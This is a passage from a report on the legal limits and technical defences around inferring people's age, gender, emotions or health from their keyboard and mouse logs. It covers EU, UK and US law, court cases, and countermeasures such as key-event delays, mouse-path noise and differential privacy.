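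That reading is open to challenge, because the Act refers to "sensitive or protected attributes" and EU discrimination law protects people from unequal treatment based on age and sex. One of the Act's recitals supports the Commission's narrower view, but the Commission's guidelines were still a draft in May 2026, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. The Act's list of high-risk systems also includes AI that targets job advertisements or evaluates workers, so an employer that showed vacancies only to people whose typing looked young could not rely on the exemption for age.

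Even where the prediction is lawful, an organisation that uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell people about it, unless the law permits the system for detecting crime. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that this duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The shop would therefore have to tell visitors that it was estimating their gender, which many of them would not otherwise suspect.

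The table summarises the Commission's reading. The GDPR applies in every case as well.

| Use of the keyboard log | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Employer infers stress from typing rhythm | Banned, with narrow medical and safety exceptions |
| Employer infers mood from the words typed | Outside the emotion ban, but may be high-risk as staff evaluation |
| Shop infers customers' mood from typing rhythm | Allowed, with notice; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
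| Shop infers age or gender from typing rhythm | Allowed, with notice; not high-risk for advertising |
| Anyone infers religion or sexual orientation from typing rhythm | Banned |

The Platform Work Directive separately protects people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. It prohibits platforms from using automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The ban applies whether or not the data is biometric, so it should also cover moods inferred from a worker's messages.

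### The United Kingdom

The UK GDPR uses the same definitions of personal, biometric and health data as the EU GDPR, but British courts don't have to follow EU rulings made after 2020, including C-184/20. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has its own test for whether an inference is special-category data, based on how certain the inference is and whether the organisation is drawing it deliberately. An employer that set out to infer a mental health problem from typing could not easily avoid the rules by arguing that its model was unreliable.

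The ICO's October 2023 guidance on monitoring workers explicitly covers keystroke monitoring. Employers should tell workers what they collect and why, choose the least intrusive method that works, and use the data for a new purpose only if it is compatible with the original one. The ICO regards keystroke monitoring as likely to be high-risk, so employers have to assess its effects on workers before starting. Like the EDPB, the ICO warns that consent is rarely suitable because of the imbalance of power. It also notes that people expect more privacy at home, where a log may capture family life as well as work.

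The UK has no specific ban on emotion recognition at work. In 2022, the ICO warned organisations about the risks of "emotion analysis" technologies and said it had yet to see any that met data protection requirements. An employer could still try to justify such a system under those requirements, but the scientific case for its necessity would be weak.

From February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened some of the other rules. A website may now collect statistics to improve its service without prior consent, if it clearly informs visitors and lets them object. On that basis, the shop might be able to record typing to find faults, but not to predict gender for advertising. Organisations also have more freedom to fully automate important decisions, though they must let people contest them, and the limits remain tighter for special-category data.

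### Enforcement

No EU or UK regulator appears to have penalised anyone for inferring age, gender or emotion from typing or mouse movements. The known cases about input logs concern the recording itself or simple measures of activity.

In 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled on the dismissal of a web developer whose employer had installed software that logged every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The employer had announced that it would record computer use, and it dismissed him after the logs showed private work during office hours. The court refused to consider the logs and ruled the dismissal invalid, because the employer had no concrete suspicion of a serious breach when it began recording. It also held that the developer's failure to object was not consent. The case predates the GDPR, but a court would reason similarly about proportionality today.

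France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 in December 2024. The company's software treated employees as inactive if they didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of three to 15 minutes, and the company could deduct unexplained time from their pay. The CNIL objected that people also work in meetings and on the phone, so the software couldn't measure working time reliably. The company had also taken screenshots and filmed its staff continuously.

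In the closest case on emotion, Hungary's regulator fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (roughly €700,000) in 2022 for using AI to detect emotions in recorded customer service calls. The bank used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back, and had not properly told callers about the analysis. It relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, but the regulator found that it had not properly weighed its interests against those of its customers.

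In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ordered Serco Leisure in February 2024 to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 workers. The company had not offered them a clear alternative, such as identity cards, and the ICO considered them unlikely to feel able to refuse because of the imbalance of power.

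## United States law on input tracking and inferred attributes

The United States has no general federal law on keyboard and mouse logs or on traits inferred from them. Protection depends on the state, and often on how a statute defines a word such as "biometric" or "contents". Most of these laws require notice rather than consent. Visitors who sue a website for recording their mouse movements usually lose in federal court unless the recording also captured something sensitive, such as a card number.

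### How three states define the data

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) defines biometric information as physical or behavioural characteristics that a business uses, or intends to use, to establish someone's identity. The examples, set out in the California Legislature's *SB 1223*, include "keystroke patterns or rhythms", provided that the data "contain identifying information". A company that stores typing profiles to check logins therefore holds biometric information. The online shop from the European examples probably doesn't, because it wanted only to guess each visitor's age and gender.

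The CCPA still applies to the shop because it protects all kinds of personal information, including inferences a business draws to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour or psychological trends. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see these inferences even if the business generated them itself, though it can keep its algorithm secret.

Age and gender get only this basic protection. The Act protects "sensitive" information more strongly, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1223* analysis. That category includes health data, and biometric information when a business uses it to identify someone.

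The CCPA also has large gaps. It applies only to for-profit businesses above a certain size, and individuals can sue under it only over some data breaches. *SB 435* (2025), a California bill to amend the CCPA's definitions, stalled in committee in August 2026.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face, but not typing. Troutman Pepper (2022), a law firm, describes California's definition as wider than Illinois's, but people can enforce the Illinois law much more easily. The Illinois law requires a company to get a written release before it collects a listed identifier, and anyone affected can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Biometric Privacy Fact Sheet* (2021) reproduces other state definitions that also list parts of the body and the voice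 but not typing.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force since 2024, protects data that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health. It expressly covers health information that a company infers from non-health data with an algorithm. A website that used cursor movements to look for signs of a neurodegenerative disorder would need the visitor's consent, unless the visitor had asked for a service that required the analysis. The Act would not normally cover guessing the visitor's gender.

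The Washington Act also counts biometric data as health data, and its definition of biometric data includes keystroke patterns that contain identifying information. The Act could therefore cover a shop that stored typing profiles to recognise returning customers, even if the shop inferred nothing about their health. Individuals can sue under the Act, but it doesn't protect people acting as employees, so it wouldn't stop an employer from using keyboard logs to look for depression in its staff.

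### California's rules on risk assessment and automated decisions

In 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) adopted new rules under the CCPA. The law firm Jackson Lewis reports that most of them took effect on 1 January 2026. Some parts of the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) have later deadlines.

One set of rules requires a business to assess whether the benefits of risky processing outweigh the harm to people's privacy. According to Baker Donelson's *Consumer Data Privacy Law Guide*, activities that require an assessment include selling or sharing personal information, processing sensitive information, some kinds of profiling, and using personal information to train emotion-recognition software. The profiling rule covers an employer that systematically observes its staff and uses software to infer their health, behaviour or performance, so it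 should cover a stress model built on keyboard logs. A business that was already doing any of these things before 2026 has until the end of 2027 to complete its assessment.

The rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions about jobs, pay, credit, housing, education or healthcare. The business must tell people beforehand, explain the outcome if they ask, and in many cases let them opt out. Choosing an advertisement doesn't count as one of these decisions. An employer can avoid these duties by having a manager make the decision, as long as the manager understands the software's score, considers other evidence and has the power to overrule the score. A stress score that only influences a manager may therefore fall outside the rules on automated decisions but still require a risk assessment.

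### What a wiretap claim must show

Because visitors can't use the CCPA to sue over recording, many have sued under older wiretapping laws instead. The 1967 California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so a class action could cost a busy website an enormous sum. Most of the cases about keyboard and mouse data concern session replay.

A plaintiff first has to show that somebody intercepted the communication. The federal Wiretap Act generally lets one party to a communication record it or agree to someone else recording it, so a website can usually authorise its own session replay supplier. California requires everyone's consent when an outsider listens in. Judges there disagree about whether a supplier is an outsider. Some treat it as a tool of the website, like a tape recorder, while others treat it as an eavesdropper if it is capable of using the recordings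 for its own purposes.

Pennsylvania's wiretap law is stricter than federal law, so a tracking script that is legal under federal law could be illegal there. In 2018, Ashley Popa added pet stairs to her cart on the Harriet Carter Gifts website. Her browser was also sending reports of her clicks and form entries to NaviStone, a marketing company she had never heard of. NaviStone argued that it couldn't have intercepted these messages because it had received them directly. In *Popa v. Harriet Carter Gifts, Inc.* (2022), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, rejected that argument. The court reasoned that the state legislature had created an exception only for police officers who pose as the intended recipient, and that a general exception would have made the law's requirement of consent from all parties meaningless.

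The plaintiff must also show that the recording captured the "contents" of a communication, meaning its substance rather than data about it. A search term clearly qualifies. Duane Morris (2025) reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a claim against Bloomingdale's, ruling that session replay captured only "record data", but that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the decision. The alleged recording included keystrokes and page views as well as mouse movements.

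A plaintiff suing under a wiretap law would probably have a weaker case if the log held key timings without the letters, since timings contain little that anyone was trying to communicate. Yet in the Korean phone study, typing data that didn't show the letters was enough to estimate people's ages well. Wiretap laws therefore protect people poorly against attribute inference, because they cover the text people type much better than their typing patterns.

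### When a website must ask for consent

Florentino Javier visited an insurance website in January 2019 and answered questions about his demographic details and medical history. A product called TrustedForm recorded a video of the whole interaction. The site told him only after he had filled in the questionnaire that clicking "View My Quote" meant accepting its privacy policy. A trial judge held that he had consented retroactively. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Florentino Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC* (2022), predicting that California's highest court would require consent before the recording began.

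A session replay script that starts when a page loads would fail this test if the visitor sees the consent banner a second later. The decision isn't binding precedent, and the court did not decide whether people can consent by implication, such as by continuing to use a site that openly discloses the recording.

Popa's case raised that question three years later. She admitted that she hadn't read Harriet Carter's privacy policy, which the site linked to at the bottom of its pages. Inside Privacy's *Implied Consent to Privacy Policy in Webpage Footer Forecloses Website Wiretapping Claim* reports that a federal judge nevertheless found in March 2025 that she had consented by using the site. An appeals court set that judgment aside a year later for a different reason. A Pennsylvania state appeals court has since been more cautious about such notices. It revived a suit against the shoe retailer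 Clarks because it wasn't clear that visitors had received adequate notice, according to Law360's *Pa. Panel Revives Clarks Website Visitor's Wiretap Suit*.

### Whether recorded mouse movements cause an injury

Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a "concrete" injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a statutory violation doesn't automatically cause such an injury. To count as concrete, an intangible harm must closely resemble a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. In privacy cases, plaintiffs usually compare their harm to intrusion into someone's private affairs or public disclosure of private facts.

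Popa brought a second suit after visiting a pet supplies website that used Clarity, Microsoft's session replay tool. She said Clarity had recorded her mouse movements and the products she clicked on. In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), the Ninth Circuit compared this to a shop assistant watching customers to see which aisles were popular. The court wrote that Clarity had gathered, at most, her pet-shop preferences and the name of her street. It accepted that recording medical or financial information might be different. MediaPost's *Microsoft Won't Face Privacy Suit Over 'Session Replay,' Court Confirms* reports that none of the court's judges voted to rehear the case.

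The Third Circuit reached the same result in August 2025 for a GameStop customer who had entered no sensitive or personal information (Bloomberg Law, *GameStop Win in Online Tracking Suit Affirmed by 3rd Circuit*, 2025). In *In re BPS Direct, LLC; Cabela's, LLC Wiretapping Litigation* (2026), the court considered eight plaintiffs whose visits to two outdoor goods sites had been recorded in the same way. It held that the six who had only browsed had suffered no concrete injury. It let the other two, who had bought something, continue because the recording had captured their full card numbers. The court reasoned that secretly recording a card number resembles searching someone's wallet.

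Appeals courts differ on how closely a new harm must match a traditional one. The Eleventh Circuit has required a plaintiff to meet each element of the traditional claim, while the Third Circuit asks whether the harm is of the same kind. They also differ on what is private. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., found an injury when a news site told Meta which videos a reader had watched, though a list of videos may seem no more intimate than a list of pet products. But the session replay rulings above consistently hold that mouse movements and clicks on ordinary products aren't enough to show an injury.

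None of these cases involved an inference of age, gender or emotion, but the BPS ruling suggests how a court might treat one. The plaintiffs argued that the replay suppliers could link their visits across many websites and identify them. The court called this "only a theoretical path to injury", because nobody had alleged that the suppliers had done it on these sites. By the same reasoning, a visitor who argued only that a company could infer her age from her cursor would lose. Someone who could show that a site had inferred an illness would have a stronger case, but few people could find that out before suing. A Californian might be able to by asking the company for its inferences under the CCPA.

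Trial courts have applied these rulings to other kinds of tracking data. Inside Privacy's *Court Applies Popa to Dismiss CIPA Pen Register Claim* describes a suit against Politico that failed because device and browser details weren't private enough. Plaintiffs must also show what happened to them individually. In February 2026, a Pennsylvania judge dismissed a claim against a hospital group because two patients hadn't detailed their own website visits, according to Inside Class Actions' *Pennsylvania Court Dismisses WESCA Suit Alleging Use of Analytics Tools* (2026).

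A defeat over standing doesn't always end the case. When Popa's suit over the pet stairs returned to the Third Circuit in *Popa v. Harriet Carter Gifts, Inc* (2026), she conceded that she had no injury a federal court could recognise. The court therefore cancelled the judgment against her and sent the case back to the Pennsylvania state courts, where she had filed it in 2019. State courts don't have to apply the federal rule on injury, so companies that win on this point may have to defend the same claim again in state court.

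Plaintiffs then need a court's permission to sue as a class, on behalf of everyone affected, since few people would pay for a lawsuit to recover $5,000. Kiefer, Landis and Thomassen (2026), in *CIPA Tracking Cases Hit Class Certification*, contrast two rulings from July 2026. A federal judge refused to certify a class against the advertising company Magnite, partly because Magnite knew each browser only by a code and couldn't tell whose it was. A California appeals court overturned a refusal to certify a class of patients who had logged in to a hospital's portal, because the hospital had their names. A bank or an exam provider, which knows its users, may therefore be more exposed to a class action than a shop with anonymous visitors.

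### Monitoring at work

No federal law requires private employers to tell staff that they log keystrokes. The Wiretap Act restricts the interception of communications, but an employer can usually rely on consent given through a computer-use policy. The Act may not cover some keyloggers. In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), a federal judge in California dismissed charges against a man accused of attaching a recorder to the cable between a colleague's keyboard and computer. The judge held that the signals in that cable weren't "electronic communications" under the Act, because they hadn't travelled over a system that affected interstate commerce.

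Three states fill part of the gap by requiring notice:

- New York employers that monitor email, phone calls or internet use must tell new employees in writing, get their acknowledgement, and post a notice at work. Penalties rise from $500 for a first violation to $3,000 for a third.
- Connecticut employers must give written notice of the types of monitoring they may use. They can skip it if they have reasonable grounds to suspect misconduct and monitoring may produce evidence. The law defines monitoring as collecting information on the employer's premises, which leaves its application to home workers in doubt.
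- Delaware employers can either show a notice each day an employee uses the company's email or internet access, or give notice once and have the employee acknowledge it. The penalty is $100 per violation.

None of these laws lets an employee refuse, and none requires the employer to disclose what it infers. A New York company could warn staff that it monitors internet use without mentioning that it scores them for stress. It could also argue that typing in an offline document isn't internet use. California gives employees more protection. Since 2023, the CCPA has entitled staff and job applicants to notice at or before collection and, on request, a copy of their data, including any inferences.

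California's legislature tried to go further in 2025. Assembly Bill 1221 would have required 30 days' notice of workplace surveillance tools and banned employers from using them to infer, among other things, an employee's emotional state. It stalled in the Assembly that year. Senate Bill 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, objecting that its notice requirements were too broad.

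### Acting on an inferred age, sex or disability

Discrimination law applies no matter how an employer learned or guessed someone's age or sex. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 or over, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers sex, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers disability. A manager who rejects an applicant because a typing model labelled her "over 50" is in the same legal position as one who worked out her age from her graduation date.

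The ADA is the clearest of the three statutes about wrong guesses. It protects people whom an employer regards as disabled, even if they are not, so an employee could have a claim if software wrongly flagged him as depressed and the company dismissed him for it. Courts disagree about whether Title VII protects someone whom an employer wrongly places in a protected group. The ADA also limits medical examinations of employees to those that are job-related and necessary for the business. An employee could argue that analysing his typing to detect depression is a medical examination.

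An employer may also break the law without intending to discriminate if its method puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. Since older people type more slowly on average, ranking staff by typing speed could have this effect even if nobody inferred their ages. The Meta employees make a similar argument in their complaint about productivity scores and leave. Under California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, software that measures reaction time or dexterity may discriminate against people with disabilities.

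Even a weak model can produce a large disparity. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate for one sex below 80% of the other's is evidence of discrimination. Suppose an employer considers only applicants whom a mouse model labels "man", and the model is right 61% of the time for both sexes. The employer would consider 61% of the men and 39% of the women, so the women's rate would be 64% of the men's. Any model used this way would fail the 80% test if it were more than about 56% accurate for both sexes, so an employer could not defend itself by arguing that its model was unreliable.

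Discrimination claims based only on unequal effects have become harder to enforce. Federal agencies largely stopped pursuing them after an executive order in April 2025, though employees can still sue. Two federal appeals courts have also ruled that job applicants, unlike existing employees, can't bring such claims over age. Since January 2026, however, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and has required them to tell people when they use AI for these purposes.

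### Inferring that a user is a child

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a website to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies if the site is aimed at children or if the operator has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is a child. A general-audience website that never asks about age can often avoid these duties. If it runs a model that labels users as children, however, a regulator might argue that it has actual knowledge.

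A single flag would be poor evidence that a company knew a user was a child, though, because most flags are wrong when few users are children. If children made up 2% of a site's users, only about 17% of the flags from a model as accurate as Uzun and colleagues' would be right. If the company responded to a flag by asking for a date of birth, and the child answered honestly, it would clearly have actual knowledge.

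A further difficulty is that a site has to record a child's typing before it can infer that the user is a child. In February 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, said it wouldn't take action against some sites for collecting data solely to determine users' ages, if they met conditions that include deleting the data promptly. The policy wouldn't protect a company that kept the logs for advertising.

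Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business can't sell the data of someone it knows to be under 16 without permission, which must come from a parent if the child is under 13. The act treats wilful disregard of a person's age as knowledge of it. A shop that inferred customers' ages to choose advertisements, then sold the data of those it had labelled "child" without permission, would have trouble defending itself.

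### Three collectors in two states

Companies that supervise exams often work for universities. The CCPA doesn't apply to public or non-profit universities, but it may apply to the companies. A separate California law limits these companies to the personal information strictly necessary for supervising the exam, which would make it difficult to justify predicting a student's age or mood. Federal education law lets students at colleges that receive federal funding inspect the records their college keeps about them. In Illinois, an exam company that scans students' faces may need a written release for the scan but not for a typing check.

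The table is for adult users and logs that aren't health data. The California entries for websites and employers apply to businesses large enough for the CCPA to cover them.

| Collector and state | Notice | Consent | Access | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website, California | At or before collection | Before an outside supplier intercepts the contents of a communication | Yes, including inferences | From sale, and from sharing for targeted advertising |
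| Website, New York | No general requirement | The website's own consent is generally enough | No general right | No general right |
| Employer, California | At or before collection | Generally not needed to log work on company computers | Yes, including inferences | From some automated decisions, from 2027 |
| Employer, New York | In writing on hiring, with acknowledgement, and posted at work | Not required | No general right | None |
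| Exam supervisor, California | At or before collection, if the CCPA applies | Not required for data strictly necessary to the exam | Under the CCPA if it applies; university records under federal law | No specific right to refuse a typing check |
| Exam supervisor, New York | No general requirement | No specific requirement for typing data | University records under federal law | No specific right to refuse a typing check |

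## Technical defences and how they fail

Defences can act on the user's device, in the browser, or at the company that collects the log. Several have defeated models trained on ordinary typing or mouse movements, but most do much worse against an adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in use and retrains the model on defended data. The most dependable protection is to keep the detailed log on the device, but that is mostly up to browser makers and the companies that want the data.

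### Delaying key events

A program on the user's device can hold back each key press and release for a random time before it passes them to the browser. The events have to stay in order, or the letters would arrive scrambled. Monaco and Tappert do this with a method they call a delay mix, which draws the delay δₙ for event *n* evenly from the range

max(δₙ₋₁ − τₙ, 0) to Δ,

where τₙ is the time since the previous event and Δ is the longest delay allowed. The lower limit is however much of the previous event's delay still has to run. Here is the word "the" from the first keyboard log, with a maximum delay of 100 ms and invented random delays. All times are in milliseconds.

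| Event | Real time | Lowest delay allowed | Delay drawn | Time the page sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t down | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| t up | 95 | 0 | 20 | 115 |
| h down | 140 | 0 | 90 | 230 |
| h up | 220 | 10 | 40 | 260 |
| e down | 265 | 0 | 15 | 280 |
| e up | 350 | 0 | 60 | 410 |

The program is holding the press of h for 90 ms, but the release comes 80 ms after the press, so the release has to wait at least 10 ms. The page would calculate dwell times of 45, 30 and 130 ms instead of 95, 80 and 85 ms, and flight times of 115 and 20 ms instead of 45 and 45 ms. The delays add an average lag of 49 ms per event in this example.

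Monaco and Tappert tested the method on three public typing datasets. They trained their models on delayed typing, so the results apply to an adaptive attacker. For age and gender, they held out one person at a time. The table gives the results for 127 people who answered open-ended questions.

| Maximum delay (ms) | Average lag (ms) | Identity | Over 30 or not | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71% | 72% | 78% |
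| 50 | 26 | 62% | 69% | 76% |
| 100 | 54 | 51% | 75% | 77% |
| 200 | 126 | 36% | 68% | 71% |
| 500 | 394 | 30% | 69% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 876 | 28% | 68% | 74% |

The delays made people much harder to identify but hardly affected the predictions of age and gender. Monaco and Tappert say this is because those predictions were already close to chance without the delays. Their explanation fits gender better than age, because always guessing the larger group in the three datasets combined would be right 68% of the time for gender but only 51% for age.

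Another likely reason is that random delays leave typing speed almost unchanged. The time from the first key press to the last can change by at most the maximum delay, however the program delays the events in between. If someone types 123 characters at 200 ms each, a 100 ms maximum changes the average interval by no more than 0.4%. Nearly all the information about age in the Korean phone study came from speed, so delays this short would not have hidden it. A program also can't pass on a key press before it happens, so it could make a fast typist look slow but couldn't make a slow typist look fast.

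Average dwell times can also still be estimated despite random delays. If the delays to key presses and releases are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100 ms, they add an error with a standard deviation of 41 ms to a single dwell time, but only 4 ms to the average of 100 dwell times.

A longer maximum eventually stops helping. Doubling it from 500 to 1,000 ms reduced identification by only one or two percentage points in each dataset. The delay rule explains why. When delays are much longer than the gaps between events, each long delay forces the next one to be long as well. If *x* is the average unused part of the maximum and τ is the average gap, then

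*x* = (*x* + τ)/2, and therefore *x* = τ.

The delays therefore fall within a range about as wide as the typist's own gaps, just below the maximum. Consistent with this, Monaco and Tappert measured an average lag of 872 to 891 ms with a maximum of 1,000 ms. That leaves 109 to 128 ms unused, so a lag of nearly a second would add only about a tenth of a second of randomness.

Monaco and Tappert also tried choosing the gaps between released events at random. At the strongest setting, this reduced identification from open-ended answers to 18%, but the average lag was 3.8 seconds and gender accuracy was still 77%.

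### Kloak and Keyboard Privacy

Kloak is a free Linux program that Monaco originally wrote to delay key events. In a notice on the original version, *kloak*, vmonaco directs users to a copy maintained by the team behind Whonix, a privacy-focused operating system. According to the instructions for Whonix's *kloak*, the default maximum delay is 100 ms, and the program doesn't hide writing style, editing habits or the rate at which a held-down key repeats.

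Whonix's guide *Keystroke and Mouse Deanonymization* reports a small test with KeyTrac, a typing recognition demo that is no longer available. When the testers trained KeyTrac on normal typing, it scored 92% to 94% on more normal typing and 15% to 19% on typing with Kloak. When they trained it with Kloak running, it scored 36% to 42%. They ran only three trials of each kind, and the guide suggests that part of the increase could come from a general resemblance between Kloak users. Still, the drop to 15% alone would overstate the protection.

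The Chrome extension Keyboard Privacy randomises how fast characters reach the page. Paul Moore and the security researcher Per Thorsheim released it, prompted by an experiment Thorsheim ran in 2015. He trained a demo site to recognise his typing in Tor Browser, which hides a user's network address, and the site still recognised him when he switched to Chrome without Tor, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome extension thwarts user profiling based on typing behavior*. Chrome Web Store's *Keyboard Privacy* listing calls the extension a proof of concept and shows 2,000 users and a last update in October 2019. The listing reports that BehavioSec, a commercial typing check, gave the defended typing a score of 0.02%, but it doesn't mention a test with a retrained model.

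A simpler defence is to write text in an offline editor and paste it into the page, as the Whonix guide recommends. The page then receives the words without any keystroke timings. This works for a long comment but is tedious in a chat, and the words may still reveal the writer's age or gender.

### Adding noise to the mouse path

*Privacy-Protecting Techniques for Behavioral Biometric Data* (2021), a survey of defences, found no defences for mouse movements. Leiva and colleagues proposed one the same year and released it as a Chrome extension. After each real mouse movement, the extension generates an extra one at a random point within a small radius of the real position. It also adds a little noise to the time so that no two events share a timestamp. If the cursor is at (130, 140) at 100 ms, the page might also receive an event at (130.2, 139.9) at 103 ms.

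Leiva and colleagues first applied this noise to the test data of their existing neural network. A radius of 0.25 pixels was enough to reduce its AUC to about 0.5 for both age and gender. They then retrained the network on noisy data, with a radius that varied between 0 and 1 pixel. Its AUC recovered to 0.607 for age and 0.631 for gender, compared with 0.712 and 0.650 without the defence.

The second result matters more because a tracking company can easily do the same. Once its predictions turned random, it could install the extension, record people of known ages through it, and train a new model. Retraining recovered about half of the network's original advantage over guessing for age and 87% of it for gender. The retrained network correctly identified the gender of 95 of 147 people, as many as without the defence. It correctly identified the age of 88, compared with 99 without the defence.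 These results suggest that the method offers only a modest benefit for age and perhaps none for gender, although Leiva and colleagues call it a robust countermeasure.

With 147 people, even that result is uncertain. The 95% range is about 0.51 to 0.70 for the retrained age AUC and 0.54 to 0.72 for gender, and both overlap widely with the ranges for the undefended network. Estimating an AUC to within 0.02 would require roughly 3,200 people.

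The first model probably failed because the format of its input changed. The extra events doubled the number of positions in each session and changed the time gaps between them, and the network's training data contained nothing like that. The information was probably still there, since a change of a quarter of a pixel is too small to hide a movement of several hundred pixels.

The log also still contains the real positions. Browsers mark script-generated events as "untrusted", so a page can discard the extension's events and recover the original path exactly. Leiva and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, though they reported in 2021 that none of the major mouse tracking companies filtered out untrusted events. They planned a program that would generate movements in the operating system, so that the browser would treat them as genuine.

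Removing detail from a mouse path should be harder to undo than adding points to it. In Whonix 18, a rewritten Kloak merges many small mouse movements into a few jumps, which hides much of the pointer's path. The Whonix guide gives no results for how well a retrained model performs on these jumps. Large jumps could still reveal how long someone took to reach a button.

Qubes OS, another security-focused system, has a similar feature that works well for typing but poorly for the mouse. A moving mouse produces so many events that they fill the queue, and nearly all of them wait exactly the maximum time. Because the delays are almost equal, the intervals between events stay almost the same. The same crowding limited Monaco and Tappert's longest delays, though less severely.

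### What browsers limit

Browsers already round the timestamps they give to web pages, mainly to make attacks on the processor harder. Chrome normally rounds to 0.1 ms, and Firefox and Safari to 1 ms, which is far too fine to hide a dwell time. Tor Browser rounds to about 17 ms, but Killourhy and Maxion found that typing-based login checks got only slightly worse at a similar resolution.

Much coarser rounding can hide identity. The 2021 survey describes work by Leinonen and colleagues in which sorting key timings into wide groups reduced identification from nearly 100% to below 10%. But rounding has the same weakness as delay when the aim is to hide age. If a browser rounded every key time down to the nearest 100 ms, the total time for a passage would shift by less than 100 ms, so average typing speed would barely change.

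*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) proposes a way to check whether a student composed an essay or copied it without keeping a record that identifies the student. It rounds the intervals between keystrokes down to multiples of 5 ms. An interval of 104 ms would become 100 ms, an error of about 4%, while a pause of 1,004 ms would become 1,000 ms, an error of about 0.4%. Condrey projects the privacy benefit but does not measure it, and the projection is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the details that identify a typist are finer than 15 ms, which is hard to reconcile with Killourhy and Maxion's result.

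Browsers also merge fast mouse movements, but they do this to save processing time. A page can get the merged positions through a function in the Pointer Events standard. Even without them, a page on an ordinary screen usually gets a new position about every 17 ms, which is more frequent than the 150 ms interval that was enough for Leiva and colleagues' predictions.

Permission prompts could give users more control. A web page needs the user's permission to use the camera and, in Safari on iPhones, to read the motion sensors. No major browser requires permission to read key or mouse events. Leiva and colleagues suggest asking for consent, or blocking any script that listens for mouse events for more than a set number of seconds. The second idea adapts Google's "privacy budget" proposal, which would have limited how much identifying information a page could collect, but Chrome hasn't adopted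 that proposal.

If every page showed a permission prompt for keyboard and mouse events, people would soon learn to click "Allow", because menus, maps and text editors all need these events. A browser could instead give most pages only the finished text of a field and the final click, and show the prompt only for pages that request every event.

Turning off JavaScript, the language tracking scripts are written in, would stop most of this collection but would also break many sites. Some tracking would still be possible, because a page's style sheet can make the browser request an image when the cursor passes over an element. The request tells the site's operator roughly when the cursor was there, but not the path it took.

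### Storing less at the collector

A company can avoid most of the risk by storing only what it needs. If a shop wants to know which checkout field confuses customers, it could store the number of times people corrected each field and discard the time of each keystroke.

The choice of total matters, however, because an employer that stores the number of keys pressed in each minute of continuous typing is storing typing speed.

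Deleting each day's log would prevent anyone from building a personal stress model, which needs weeks of sessions. An age model, however, could make its prediction before the deletion. Daily deletion would still limit the damage from a leak such as Meta's.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies it if

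Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

for every set of possible results *S* and every two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0, the result would be equally likely whatever that person's data contained.

Suppose the shop wants to publish the average dwell time of 1,000 visitors. It limits each visitor's average to between 50 and 150 ms, so that changing one visitor's data can move the overall average by at most 0.1 ms. It then adds random noise from a Laplace distribution centred at zero, with a scale of 0.1/ε ms. With ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.28 ms, so the published average is still accurate.

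If an online shop applies a privacy defence only to the average it publishes from visitors' keyboard logs, the defence protects visitors only from people who see that average. The shop still has the raw logs and can predict each visitor's age from them. If it also published averages by age group, anyone could learn that older people hold keys down longer and use this to estimate a stranger's age from their log.

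In local differential privacy, each visitor's device adds noise before sending anything. The formula must then hold for any two records the device might send. One visitor's average can vary by 100 ms, so the same ε requires noise with a standard deviation of 283 ms. This noise hides the individual almost completely, but the average over 1,000 visitors is still accurate to within about 9 ms.

The guarantee of local differential privacy can be weaker than it sounds. If an attacker starts with even odds on someone's gender, the guarantee limits the chance of a correct guess to e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 0.5, the limit is 62%, slightly above the 61% accuracy of the undefended mouse model from a single session. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 52.5%. Privacy loss also adds up across reports, so ten reports at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 1 and a limit of 73%.

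The 2021 survey describes a test of this trade-off that used eye movements rather than keyboard or mouse data. Steil and colleagues added differentially private noise to data from people reading in virtual reality. Gender predictions fell to about 50% accuracy, while a model still correctly identified whether someone was reading a comic, a newspaper or a textbook about 55% to 70% of the time.

### Encrypted computation and hidden attributes

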